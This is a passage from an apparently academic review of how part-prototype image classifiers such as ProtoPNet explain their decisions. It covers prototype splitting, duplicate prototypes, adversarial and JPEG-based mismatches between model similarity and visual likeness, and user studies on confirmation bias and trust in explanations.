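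1. The user looks at the prototype's strongest patches and labels each one as concept A, concept B or something else.
2. YoursProtoP copies the prototype's filter and its weights in the final layer, so there are now two identical prototypes.
3. It trains only these two filters. One learns to respond to the patches labelled A, the other to those labelled B, and both learn to stay below about 0.1 on patches that belong to other prototypes.
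4. It gives the two prototypes new weights in the final layer and trains those weights briefly.

The third step works because the softmax makes all prototypes compete, so when one copy's response to a patch rises, the other's falls.

No user would want to inspect hundreds of prototypes, so an algorithm selects candidates. It links two patches of a prototype if their latent vectors are similar enough, then looks for groups in which every patch is linked to every other. A prototype with two such groups is a candidate, and the algorithm ranks candidates by how far apart the groups are. The algorithm can only find differences that exist in latent space. If the filters gave suns and dogs the same vector, the algorithm would put them in one group.

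Michalski and colleagues recruited 54 people, 18 for each of three collections of photographs. Each person judged the 10 prototypes that the algorithm had ranked as most inconsistent.

| | Birds | Cars | Cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes judged inconsistent | 91.7% | 86.1% | 70.6% |
| Splits judged more consistent | 88.3% | 84.2% | 80.4% |
| Agreement between users on labels | 89% | 87% | 50% |
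| Agreement between users and the algorithm | 92% | 78% | 54% |
| Average time (minutes:seconds) | 6:09 | 9:45 | 7:58 |

The first row confirms that the algorithm finds prototypes that people also consider inconsistent. It doesn't show how common they are, because nobody judged a random selection. The second row may be too favourable, because users rated the result of a split they had just requested, and there was no comparison such as a random split. For cats and dogs, users often disagreed about the labels. Michalski and colleagues suspect that many of these prototypes combine more than two concepts, which the method can separate only in several rounds.

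For the 10 selected bird prototypes, automatic splitting raised purity from 0.84 to 0.90, and accuracy stayed at 84.3 per cent. Users judged over 90 per cent of these prototypes inconsistent, yet even before splitting their purity was far above ProtoPNet's average. A prototype can evidently have a high purity score and still contain a mixture that viewers notice at once, such as throats and heads of different colours.

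Repeated splitting may reduce accuracy. Michalski and colleagues tested it on FunnyBirds, a collection of computer-generated birds assembled from 26 parts. Accuracy fell as they split more prototypes, while most of the gain in consistency came from the first few splits.

### Whether more patches settle the meaning

All three methods show or measure a prototype through a set of patches, usually the ones it responds to most strongly. If ten patches have something obvious in common, readers may conclude that the prototype represents it, even if the prototype also responds to other things.

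A prototype's best matches often share many features, which makes it hard to tell which ones matter. Ten heads of red-bellied woodpeckers all show a red crown, a long beak and a pale cheek, and an eleventh would add almost no information. Patches from other species are more useful because they may have some of these features without the others. If the prototype also matches a red-crowned bird with a short beak, a long beak can't be essential. But Ma and colleagues report that when species share prototypes, the concepts usually seem less clear.

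The strongest matches are also a poor guide to weaker ones. If 26 per cent of a prototype's matches showed something other than heads, ten patches drawn at random from all its matches would still all show heads about 1 time in 20 (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Displays select the highest-scoring patches rather than a random sample, and a mixture may be least visible among those.

In *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification*, Sun, van Midden and colleagues (2025) asked pathologists to name the features a model found in tissue slides. A slide is too large to process whole, so it is cut into patches, and a sparse autoencoder describes each patch with a few active features, much as in FaCT. The researchers collected 10,000 normal and 10,000 tumour patches and showed the pathologists the 10 that activated each feature most. A pathologist judged that 75 per cent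 of the features found in a breast cancer collection and 86 per cent of those in a prostate cancer collection had a single meaning.

These names describe a very small part of what the features respond to. In the training data, 74 features were active at least once, and an average patch activated about 10 of them, so the average feature is active in roughly 14 per cent of patches. At that rate, it would respond to about 2,700 of the 20,000 patches, of which the pathologist would see 10.

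Patches where a feature is only weakly active also affect the diagnosis, because the classifier adds up the feature's activation over the whole slide, weighted by how much attention it gives each patch. Suppose the attention is equal, and a feature has an activation of 5 in 10 patches and 0.1 in 2,000 others. The strong patches then contribute 50 and the weak ones 200. If the weak patches show something different, a name based on the strong patches is correct for only a fifth of the feature's effect on the diagnosis.

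Sun and colleagues also acted on such judgements by switching off features that represented blurred areas, tissue borders and other artefacts, then retraining the classifier. Accuracy rose from 90.7 to 92.6 per cent for breast cancer and stayed at 91.6 per cent for prostate cancer, but the classifier became slightly worse at ranking tumour slides above normal ones for both cancers. Removing the features did no serious harm, but this can't confirm that each one had only the meaning seen in its ten patches.

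The best evidence that a prototype's weaker matches can show the same part as its strongest comes from PIP-Net. Nauta and colleagues used PartImageNet, a collection of images of everyday objects and animals with outlined parts, and examined every patch that scored above 0.5 instead of only the top ten. On average, 92 per cent of a prototype's patches overlapped the same part. The test is lenient because a patch counts even if it only touches the edge of a large part. It also leaves out scores below 0.5, which still add to a class's total. Still, checking every match above a threshold is a much better basis for naming a prototype than checking only the ten strongest.

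### Several prototypes on one region

Conversely, several prototypes can respond to the same thing. Nauta and colleagues show two ProtoPNet prototypes with the same ten best patches, like the identical pairs in the study of importance scores. Duplicates make the evidence look stronger than it is, because a viewer who sees five matches may count five reasons for the label even when all five come from one patch of red feathers.

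*This Looks Distinctly Like That* attributes the problem to neural collapse, a tendency of classifiers late in training to give all the images of a class nearly the same internal vector. If the latent patches of a class converge on their average, its prototypes will converge there too. The paper's method, Adaptive Manifold Prototypes (AMP), prevents any two prototypes of a class from coinciding by forcing them to be orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and lies at right angles to the others.

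Two different prototypes can still mark the same place in an image. AMP scores a latent patch by squaring its dot product with the prototype. For example, the prototype (1, 0) scores the latent patches (0.7, 0.7), (0.6, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.6) as 0.49, 0.36 and 0.01, and the prototype (0, 1) scores them as 0.49, 0.01 and 0.36. Both respond most to the first patch, so a viewer would see the same region twice. AMP therefore adds one penalty for similarity maps that overlap and another for maps that spread out.

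| Version of AMP, tested on birds | Accuracy | Consistent prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88.4% | 76.8% |
| Without orthonormal prototypes | 85.2% | 65.0% |
| Without the overlap penalty | 88.1% | 74.6% |

The orthonormal prototypes clearly help, but consistency is only indirect evidence about duplicates, because ten prototypes that all mark the beak in every photograph would be perfectly consistent. More direct evidence comes from a separate evaluation, in which 50 people rated the regions marked by AMP as more distinct than those marked by ProtoPNet and TesNet.

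Carretero and colleagues counted how many prototypes coincide in OPAL. Each species has five fixed prototypes, all at right angles to one another and to those of other species. At every grid position, a softmax is applied across all the prototypes, so a high value for one leaves little for the rest. The collapse score measures how many of a species' prototypes peak at the same position. It is 0 if all five positions differ, 75 if the five prototypes occupy only two positions, and 100 if all five coincide.

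| Photographs | Collapse without competition | Collapse with competition |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 77.3 | 1.7 |
| Cars | 78.7 | 1.4 |
| Cats and dogs | 93.2 | 1.0 |
| Dogs | 93.6 | 4.9 |
| Flowers | 72.1 | 0.1 |

The prototypes were orthonormal in both columns. Without competition, they still peaked at about two positions or fewer on average, so orthogonality in latent space was not enough to separate them in the photograph. They almost always peaked at different positions when there was competition.

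But different positions can still fall on the same part. Five neighbouring positions on one head would give a collapse score of 0, although their receptive fields overlap almost completely. OPAL's consistency score is also only 50.5 per cent, about the same as PIP-Net's, so many of its prototypes mark different body parts in different photographs. When Carretero and colleagues gave each species ten prototypes instead of five, most still marked informative regions, but a few marked parts of the image with little relevance, including the background.

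## When the model's similarity is not visual likeness

Showing several patches for a prototype helps viewers only if a high similarity score means that two patches look alike. The score measures the distance between two vectors, and nothing in its formula refers to human sight. The phrase "this looks like that" nevertheless assumes that patches with a high score look alike. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) spells out the assumption that ProtoPNet rates two image patches as similar if and only if they look similar to a person.

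The argument is based on how people use the display, which is meant to explain a decision by a visible resemblance. When one person explains a decision to another this way, it works only if both find the parts similar for the same reasons. If the network's reasons are different from the viewer's, the viewer would have to interpret the latent patches directly, which nobody can do.

The equivalence combines two claims:

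- from model to person: if the score is high, the patches look alike;
- from person to model: if the patches look alike, the score is high.

Viewers rely on the first claim whenever they treat a displayed pair as a reason for the label. They rely on the second when they conclude from a low score that a part is missing, or when they expect two photographs that look the same to get the same explanation.

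Even if both claims held for every pair, the network and a person could still judge similarity for different reasons. If red crowns and long beaks always occurred together, a network that compares beaks and a person who compares colours would agree on every pair.

The second claim is also too strict for a network that has to tell apart species with almost identical wings, such as the chipping sparrow and the field sparrow. A fairer requirement is that the network give similar scores to two copies of a photograph that a person can hardly tell apart.

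### A head matched to a stomach

To test the first claim, Hoffmann and colleagues take a correctly classified photograph and one of its best-matching prototypes, such as a head prototype that matches the bird's head. They choose another place in the photograph, such as the stomach, and search for small pixel changes that make this quantity as large as possible:

average similarity at the new place − average similarity at the old place

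The search takes 40 steps and changes only the patches whose scores it targets. It can change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, so a value of 120 must stay between 112 and 128.

In the "Head on Stomach" example, which gave the experiment its name, the altered photograph looks the same as before, and ProtoPNet still classifies it correctly. But the head prototype now matches the stomach, with a higher score than it had at the head. A viewer would see the right species and a strong match, with a rectangle around the wrong part of the bird.

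Hoffmann and colleagues then repeated the search on 200 correctly classified photographs, trying the five best-matching prototypes for each. They counted a photograph as a success if at least one of the five scored higher at the new place than at the old one. The search succeeded for 99.5 per cent of photographs with a ProtoPNet built on ResNet-18 and for 93.0 per cent with one built on ResNet-34.

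This way of counting is generous, because if the five attempts were independent, a success rate of 41 per cent for each prototype would be enough to reach 93 per cent. The new place could also be anywhere else in the photograph, so not every success matches a head to a stomach.

Such small changes can have a large effect because they all push in the same direction. In a sum of 1,000 pixel values, each with a weight of 1 or −1, changing every value by 0.03, up or down at random, typically changes the sum by about 1, because most of the changes cancel out. If each change has the same sign as its weight, the sum changes by 30. A deep network repeats this over many layers. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, point out that an unconstrained network can turn an arbitrarily small change in the image into an arbitrarily large one in latent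 space.

The first claim also fails when researchers start from the vector instead of the photograph. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) took images of pure noise and adjusted each one until a network's internal numbers at a chosen layer nearly matched those for a natural photograph. People then sorted the resulting images into 16 categories.

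People did little better than chance at recognising images generated to match photographs in the last layers of ten image classifiers, although the classifiers gave these images the same labels as the original photographs. Many of the images looked like noise. Other networks often failed to recognise them too, which suggests that networks differ in which images they treat as the same.

None of these classifiers used prototypes, and the images were artificial. But ProtoPNet compares vectors from a late layer of the same kind of network, so a small distance between two vectors does not guarantee that the corresponding image patches look alike.

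### A wing matched to a car door

Baniecki and Biecek gave a bird classifier prototypes from car photographs and found mismatched pairs without altering the bird photographs. The classifier was ProtoViT, a part-prototype network built on a vision transformer, which divides an image into small pieces and relates them to one another. A ProtoViT prototype consists of up to four pieces, each adding at most 1 to the similarity score, so the highest possible score is 4.

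The table shows how many birds ProtoViT classified correctly with prototypes from three sources: the bird photographs used for training, photographs of other bird species, and photographs of cars.

| Underlying network | Training birds | Other bird species | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |

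Random guessing among 200 species would be correct 0.5 per cent of the time. With the first network, car prototypes worked as well as prototypes from unfamiliar birds. The smallest network lost 6.7 percentage points of accuracy with car prototypes, so the source of the prototypes can matter.

A reader can easily invent an explanation for many of the resulting pairs. One prototype matches black wings with black car doors, which are both dark panels on the side of a body. Another matches a bird's belly with a headlight, and a third seems to match a black head with a dim car window. In a photograph of a least auklet, a small seabird, the most important match paired the bird's eye with a headlight, scoring 3.23 out of 4. Both are round and stand out from their surroundings. Baniecki and Biecek offer some of these readings themselves, but warn that such intuition is only "a biased approximation"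 of what the network learned.

Some of the stories may be partly true. The network matches the blue parts of lazuli buntings with blue parts of cars, so colour probably contributes to those scores. But no viewer could explain the match between the wing and the car door by saying that the network had recognised a wing. If the same prototype had come with a picture of a black wing, most people would have given that explanation.

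Thinking of prototypes as landmarks helps explain the high accuracy. A sailor can find a ship's position from its distances to a church, a lighthouse and a factory chimney, though the ship resembles none of them. Similarly, scores against car patches can help identify a bird if they differ from species to species, because the final layer can learn which combination of scores belongs to which species.

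The rest of the network had learned from bird photographs, and someone had chosen the car pictures on purpose. The result therefore shows that high accuracy can't confirm that prototypes are meaningful, but it doesn't show that ordinary bird prototypes are meaningless.

### Two copies of a photograph with different scores

To test the second claim, Hoffmann and colleagues used JPEG compression, a common way of storing photographs that saves space by discarding detail and leaves faint traces in the pixels. They picked 100 of the 200 bird species at random, compressed all photographs of those species at a quality setting of 20 per cent, and left the photographs of the other 100 unchanged. They then trained ProtoPNet on the mixture, which they compare to a collection assembled from several sources.

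They took photographs of the compressed species that ProtoPNet classified correctly in compressed form. They noted the best-matching prototype and its score, then gave the network the uncompressed original of the same photograph. In the published examples, the score dropped sharply. The other scores did not shrink in proportion, and the best-matching prototypes often differed between the two copies. A viewer could therefore get two different explanations for what looks like the same photograph.

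The accuracy figures show how much the networks had come to depend on compression:

| Underlying network | Same 100 species compressed | Nothing compressed |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG19 | 81.1% | 49.6% |

The photographs of the other 100 species are the same in both tests, so the entire drop comes from the compressed half. If both halves contain about the same number of test photographs, accuracy on the compressed species fell by twice the difference in the table, or between 63 and 72 percentage points.

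The figures in the first column are also higher than the 75.8, 79.6 and 76.4 per cent reached by ProtoPNets that Hoffmann and colleagues trained on ordinary photographs. Compression probably helped by ruling out half of the species at once.

Viewers can't tell this from the display. They see a bird's head from a compressed training photograph next to one from a compressed test photograph, and would assume the high score comes from the resemblance between the heads. But the head in the uncompressed copy of the test photograph resembles the prototype just as much and scores much lower, so the visible resemblance can't be the whole reason.

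Hoffmann and colleagues did not ask other people whether the two copies look alike. At a quality of 20 per cent, someone who looked closely might notice slightly blocky textures, but few people would suspect that these had anything to do with the species.

### How far different training helps

Hoffmann and colleagues tried to repair both problems by changing the training. Against crafted noise, they used adversarial training, which adds harmful noise to the training photographs while keeping the correct labels. The last column shows the share of photographs in which the search could still move a match:

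| Underlying network | Training | Accuracy | Match moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ordinary | 75.8% | 99.5% |
| | adversarial | 56.3% | 34.0% |
| ResNet-34 | ordinary | 79.6% | 93.0% |
| | adversarial | 58.8% | 27.0% |

The search succeeds much less often after adversarial training, but accuracy falls by about 20 percentage points, which few users would accept. The drop may be smaller elsewhere. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) reports that adversarial training improved performance on recordings that differ from the training data. It also made explanations more stable in AudioProtoPNet, a prototype network for bird sounds.

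Compression was easier to deal with. Hoffmann and colleagues gave every training photograph a 50 per cent chance of being compressed, regardless of species, so that compression no longer helped predict the label. The difference between the two tests shrank from more than 31 percentage points to less than 2. On uncompressed photographs, accuracy ranged from 1.9 points below that of an ordinary ProtoPNet to 0.6 points above it. The scores also varied less between the two copies, though some differences remained.

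This remedy works only if someone already suspects compression. *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (2023) recommends training on the image variations likely to occur in the intended use, but nobody can list them all in advance.

Khan and colleagues propose a more general remedy, which is to limit how much the network can stretch distances. Under this limit, changing an image by a distance d never moves its latent vector by more than L × d. If the prediction stays the same as long as the latent vector moves by no more than ε, it also stays the same for any change to the image of up to ε / L. With ε = 0.5, a limit of L = 2 protects against changes of up to 0.25, while L = 100 protects only against changes of up to 0.005. However, lowering L also brings the latent vectors closer together, which reduces ε, so the protection grows less than it would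 if ε stayed fixed.

During training, Khan and colleagues add a little random noise to each image and penalise the network if the latent vector moves too far. On handwritten digits, their prototype classifier classified 52.9 per cent of images correctly under an attack that made networks without this limit fail almost completely. Training covers only random changes, so it can't guarantee that the limit holds everywhere. The tests also used small image collections with ten classes and one prototype per class, covering the whole image. They measured whether predictions stayed correct, but not whether a prototype kept matching the same part.

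A network that resists small changes to an image may still treat two images as the same when people see no likeness between them. Feather and colleagues found that some changes to a network made its matched images easier for people to recognise without making the network more resistant to noise, so the two problems need separate tests. None of the changes they tried made the images from late layers as recognisable as natural photographs.

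### Whether manipulation is a special case

Defenders of prototype displays can object that researchers had to engineer these failures. A birdwatcher using such a model would not encounter photographs altered pixel by pixel or bird prototypes replaced with cars. Crafted noise also fools networks without prototypes, so this weakness is hardly specific to prototype displays.

Hoffmann and colleagues concede much of this. They call the noise result "not overly surprising" and write that ProtoPNet's explanations are usually understandable. They describe their paper as a call for caution and do not dispute that prototypes are useful in general.

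The objection is right about how often such failures occur. The noise experiment and the benchmark that alters pixels outside the rectangle both measure the worst case. Neither they nor the car prototypes show how often a match is misplaced in an ordinary photograph. But a few clear counterexamples are enough to refute the assumption that a plausible pair proves a shared reason. To trust a particular pair, a viewer needs further evidence, such as a test that changes the part in question and measures the effect on the score.

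The JPEG result is harder to dismiss as manipulation. Nobody designs JPEG compression to fool a particular network, and the researchers did not search for the most harmful compression. They did choose which species to compress, but similar patterns also arise by accident.

Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) found in *Fake or JPEG?* that the real photographs in GenImage, a collection for training programs to detect AI-generated pictures, are JPEG files, while the generated pictures are uncompressed. A detector trained on part of this collection correctly recognised 80.5 per cent of a separate set of uncompressed real photographs. Slight compression of the same photographs raised the figure to 94.8 per cent, and strong compression raised it to 100 per cent. Because the photographs were real, compression could not have removed traces of an image generator, so the detector must have treated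 compression itself as a sign of a real photograph.

Researchers are still finding such patterns. On GenImage, strong compression seemed to improve a detector, an odd result that *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) traces to the same difference in file formats. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) checked 250 real and 250 generated images from another collection. All the real images had been saved with one set of compression settings and all the generated ones with another, so a program could separate them without using any pixel data.

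The detectors in these studies have no prototypes, so the studies show only that the conditions of the JPEG experiment occur in practice. A prototype display can expose some accidental clues. Elhadri and colleagues show a PIP-Net prototype for coloured patches that appear only in pictures of benign skin lesions, and a viewer can see at once that the patches aren't part of the lesion. Compression traces are much harder to spot because they are faint and spread over the whole picture.

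Random noise can also move matches. Huang and colleagues added it to test photographs and checked whether the box around each prototype's best match still contained the same body parts. It did in only 54 to 60 per cent of cases for ProtoPNet, depending on the underlying network, and in 64 to 72 per cent for their improved network.

The test is strict, because a slight shift of the box can add or remove a part. The noise may also have been strong, since its standard deviation of 0.2 would be plainly visible if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Still, the result is some evidence that matches can be unstable even without a deliberate attack.

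The JPEG result therefore only partly answers the objection. It shows that an ordinary file format can make the score diverge from visible likeness, but only in a network trained on data where compression is linked to the label. There is no evidence of such a link in the usual bird photographs. To find out how often ordinary pairs mislead, researchers have to compare the scores for unaltered photographs with people's similarity ratings.

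Hoffmann and colleagues worry more about medical images than about birds. People can easily see that a bird's stomach is not a head, but they might mistake a misplaced match in a scan for a discovery about the disease. Scans from different devices also contain different kinds of noise. Hoffmann and colleagues suspect that the noise in magnetic resonance and ultrasound images could affect the scores as compression did, but they did not test this.

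## Confirmation bias in reading prototype patches

Research on how people test their own ideas gives reason to doubt that viewers will notice the faults in a prototype display. Nickerson (1998) reviews this research in *Confirmation Bias* and defines the bias as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favour "existing beliefs, expectations, or a hypothesis in hand". People do this without meaning to, even when they have nothing at stake. Someone who doesn't care whether a bird is a woodpecker may still look mainly for signs that it is one.

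### Testing an idea only on cases that fit

In a 1960 experiment, the psychologist Peter Wason gave people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to find the rule they followed. People could propose other sets of three numbers, and Wason told them whether each set fitted the rule. Someone who guessed "increasing by 2" would typically try sets such as 6, 8, 10 and hear "yes" every time. But the rule was "increasing numbers". Every set that increases by 2 also fits that rule, so no number of such tests could expose the mistake. Testing a set that broke the guessed rule, such as 2, 4, 7, would have exposed it.

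Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, call this habit the positive test strategy. People who follow it examine cases where they expect to find a property, or cases they already know have it. Klayman and Ha argue that the strategy often works well. If Wason's rule had been "consecutive even numbers", a positive test such as 1, 3, 5 would have shown that the guess "increasing by 2" was too broad. Positive tests of this type fail only when the guess is too narrow. Choosing them also doesn't prove that someone wants confirmation. Nickerson cites an early objection that a person might propose 3, 5, 7 to rule out the idea that the numbers must be even.

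Someone who studies a prototype faces a similar task, with patches instead of numbers. Suppose a viewer thinks that a prototype represents a woodpecker's head:

| Case | What the viewer could learn from it | In a typical display? |
|---|---|---|
| A head that matches | The idea fits, but so may others | Yes |
| Something else that matches | The prototype responds to more than heads | Rarely |
| A head that doesn't match | A head alone is not enough | Rarely |

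Unlike Wason's participants, the viewer doesn't choose the tests and sees only the network's best matches. If one of them is a red wing, the viewer can tell that "head" is too narrow. But matches alone can't show that "head" is too broad. If the prototype responds only to red crowns, every match will be a head, and the viewer will never see the heads without red crowns that would reveal the mistake.

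Nickerson explains the underlying mistake with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if an idea is true divided by its probability if the idea is false. Suppose the prototype represents either any woodpecker's head or only a red crown. A red-crowned head might match with a probability of 0.9 in both cases, so the ratio is 1 and the match doesn't help to choose between them. A head without red might match with a probability of 0.9 if the prototype represents heads and 0.1 if it represents red crowns. A match would then favour heads by 9 to 1, and a non-match would favour red crowns by 9 to 1. According to Nickerson, people often consider only how well an observation fits their own idea and forget to consider how well it would fit another.

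### How the display encourages the bias

A typical prototype explanation gives viewers little reason to consider another idea:

1. Viewers see the prediction first. The name "red-bellied woodpecker" may lead them to expect a red crown before they have looked at any patch.
2. The pairs all support that prediction. ProtoPNet's evidence for a species comes almost entirely from that species' own prototypes, so an explanation of one prediction can leave out the patches of a close rival.
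3. The rectangle suggests a part. If it surrounds a head, viewers have a ready name for what they see, even if the score came from a colour or from pixels outside the frame.
4. There are no near misses. Viewers don't see similar-looking patches that scored low, so they can't find out which differences matter to the network.

*Mitigating Confirmation Bias through Hand-Drawing Videos* (2026), a study of how people read charts, lists ambiguity among the conditions that can contribute to confirmation bias. Visual cues can strengthen the bias by drawing attention to patterns that fit what readers already believe. A prototype patch is ambiguous because it shows several properties at once, and its rectangle is a strong visual cue. The study also cites evidence that people draw better conclusions from data if they first sketch what they expect to see. A comparable precaution for prototypes would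 be to hide the species' name until viewers have written down what they think the patches have in common.

These are reasons to expect the bias, but only experiments can establish whether viewers of prototype displays show it and how strongly.

### Accepting a prediction and misreading a patch

Confirmation bias could lead a viewer to accept a wrong prediction or to misread a patch by finding an expected concept in it. Either error can occur without the other. A viewer may accept a correct species prediction but think a prototype represents webbed feet when it responds to red ones, as in an earlier example. Another may understand every prototype and still accept a wrong prediction because two species share the features the prototypes represent.

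Misreading a patch also has wider consequences than accepting a wrong prediction, which leads to a mistake about only one bird. Someone who misreads a patch may be right about this bird but will have false expectations about others. For example, they won't expect the network to struggle with black-and-white photographs.

### How HIVE tested viewers

In *HIVE* (Human Interpretability of Visual Explanations), Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) measured how readily people accept predictions that come with a visual explanation. They ran 19 studies with 50 online workers each, or 950 participants in total. On average, participants rated their knowledge of machine learning between having heard of it and knowing the basics.

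Kim and colleagues compared four types of explanation:

- GradCAM, which produces a heatmap for an ordinary network after training;
- BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small regions of an image and displays it as a heatmap;
- ProtoPNet, with its pairs of patches;
- ProtoTree, with its sequence of decisions.

All four methods explained classifications of birds, and the two heatmap methods were also tested on everyday objects. Participants never saw the names of the species, so they couldn't answer from their knowledge of birds. This also removed one likely source of bias, because a name can lead people to expect features such as a red crown. Participants knew only that the model had chosen some species and that the patches came from that species.

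The supplementary material for *HIVE* describes how Kim and colleagues simplified ProtoPNet's display. They kept the prototypes, their source photographs and the matching regions, but removed the heatmaps, the similarity scores, the weights and the total for the species. They also shuffled the prototypes, which ProtoPNet normally lists from highest to lowest score, so that the order would not influence how similar people found each pair.

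In the agreement task, each participant judged 10 predictions, 5 correct and 5 incorrect, one at a time in random order. Participants who saw prototypes rated the similarity of each pair from 1 to 4, then rated the prediction on another four-point scale, from confident that it was incorrect to confident that it was correct.

### How often viewers believed wrong predictions

The table shows how often participants considered a bird prediction correct. In two of the studies, Kim and colleagues added three example photographs of the predicted species to the heatmap, because prototypes already come with source photographs.

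| Explanation | Believed when right | Believed when wrong | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 |
| GradCAM with examples | 83.2% | 63.2% | 20.0 |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 |
| BagNet with examples | 83.6% | 55.6% | 28.0 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 |

With every type of explanation, participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions. The share was similar for everyday objects, at 55.2 per cent for GradCAM and 64.4 per cent for BagNet without examples. Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations lead people to trust even wrong predictions.

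For ProtoPNet, the evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. Participants varied so much (the standard deviation was 35.9 points) that the 53.6 per cent has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, a range that includes 50 per cent. Their average confidence rating for wrong predictions was 2.4, just below the scale's midpoint of 2.5, compared with 2.7 or 2.8 for the other three methods without examples. As a group, they were undecided about wrong predictions rather than convinced by them, and they were about as good at spotting them as they would have been by guessing.

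In the study, people accepted wrong predictions more often with GradCAM's heatmaps than with ProtoPNet's rectangular patches. When GradCAM came with example photographs, the gap shrank from 13.6 to 9.6 points, which could be chance with 50 people in each group. People shown BagNet's explanations with examples distinguished right from wrong predictions better than those shown ProtoPNet's. These figures give no reason to think that prototypes are unusually persuasive or unusually good at revealing errors.

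### How sure a convinced viewer should be

Take a network that is right 80 per cent of the time, about as accurate as the ProtoPNet in this study (79.9 per cent). Suppose that viewers believe 73.2 per cent of its right predictions and 53.6 per cent of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 predictions, they would then believe and reject the following numbers:

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believed | 586 | 107 | 693 |
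| Rejected | 214 | 93 | 307 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Of the 693 predictions that viewers believe, 586 are right, or about 85 per cent. Viewers could already have been 80 per cent sure before seeing the explanation, so finding it convincing should make them only slightly surer. This is because they are only about 1.4 times as likely to believe a right prediction as a wrong one (0.732 / 0.536). The same calculation gives 84 per cent for BagNet and 81 per cent for GradCAM and ProtoTree, all without example photographs.

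Rejecting a prediction is even less informative. Of the 307 predictions that viewers reject, 214, or about 70 per cent, are right. Viewers would judge 679 predictions correctly (586 right ones accepted and 93 wrong ones rejected), whereas someone who ignored the explanations and accepted everything would judge 800 correctly.

The example assumes that people would believe predictions at the same rates if one in five were wrong instead of one in two. They might well believe more of the predictions if they knew the network was usually right. The example also shows that accepting most predictions need not be a mistake. The danger is that viewers treat the patches as a check on the network when the patches barely help them tell right predictions from wrong ones.

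### Choosing between four explanations

The distinction task was meant to reduce confirmation bias by making people compare rival answers. Participants saw four explanations for the same photograph, each supporting a different species, and chose the one they thought was correct. Random guessing would be correct 25 per cent of the time.

| Explanation | Model was right | Model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
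| GradCAM | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 54.5% | not tested |
| ProtoTree | 33.8% | not tested |

Participants in the ProtoPNet study did much better than chance, so its patches contain useful information. But each participant judged only four photographs, all of which the network had classified correctly, so the result doesn't show whether comparing rival patches helps people catch a mistake. In the GradCAM study, people did no better than chance when the model was wrong. Kim and colleagues limited the ProtoPNet task because the model's explanations are complex, and it still took about twice as long as the GradCAM and BagNet studies.

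ProtoTree's low figure is hard to compare with the others. Participants saw most of the tree's path and made only the last two decisions themselves, by judging whether each prototype was present in the photograph. They scored 86.5 per cent on a practice tree for sorting fruit, so they understood how a decision tree works and probably had difficulty judging the prototypes.

### Whether viewers and networks agree on similarity

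Kim and colleagues also compared participants' similarity ratings with the networks' own scores. For ProtoTree, the correlation was 0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. For ProtoPNet, they report a rank correlation of −0.52 in the agreement task (p = 0.12) and −0.25 in the distinction task (p = 0.49). They conclude that both networks compute similarity differently from how people judge it.

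The conclusion is well supported for ProtoTree but not for ProtoPNet. Both of ProtoPNet's p-values are consistent with only 10 data points, probably the average ratings for a species' 10 prototypes in order of their scores. If rank 1 is the closest match, a negative correlation means that people gave higher ratings to the pairs the network scored higher. Kim and colleagues seem to read it this way, since they stress that they found no significant negative correlation. A value of −0.52 would then indicate moderate agreement, but with 10 points only a correlation beyond about −0.63 would be statistically significant. The study therefore establishes neither agreement nor a gap between ProtoPNet and people.

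Participants' ratings fit their own decisions. In ProtoPNet's agreement task, they rated the similarity of the pairs at an average of 2.9 out of 4 when they believed the prediction and 2.0 when they rejected it. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that people understood how the model reasons, because they favoured the species whose prototypes looked most similar. Confirmation bias could produce the same pattern if people who already believed a prediction saw more likeness in its patches. This is less likely because participants rated the pairs before giving their verdict, but they could see all the pairs at once and may have formed an opinion before rating any.

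People also thought they understood the method better than their results suggest. After finishing ProtoPNet's agreement task, they rated their understanding at 4.0 ("good"), then lowered it to 3.7 once they saw their score. They still valued the explanations. They wanted a model without explanations to be 5.8 percentage points more accurate before they would switch to it for a low-risk use such as identifying birds, and 9.4 points more accurate for a high-risk use such as driving.

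### What could explain the false acceptance

HIVE measures whether people accept wrong predictions, but they may do so for reasons other than confirmation bias. When an accurate network makes a mistake, it often picks a similar species, so the patches do look alike and might convince an unbiased viewer too. Participants may also have assumed that a computer program is usually right, or preferred to agree.

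A group that saw predictions without explanations would help distinguish these possibilities, but HIVE has no such group. Kim and colleagues argue that without species names or explanations, participants would have had nothing to judge by. That is true, but the group would still have shown how often people say "correct" by default. If they did so 60 per cent of the time, ProtoPNet's patches would have made people more sceptical of wrong predictions.

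Another solution is to show some participants an uninformative explanation. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports such an experiment with 242 people, who studied examples of a classifier's decisions and then tried to predict new ones. The uninformative explanations tested whether explanations help merely by making people pay more attention. They made people worse at predicting the classifier's decisions than no explanation did. A version for prototypes could show some participants randomly chosen patches of the predicted species instead of the prototypes, and compare how often each group believes the prediction.

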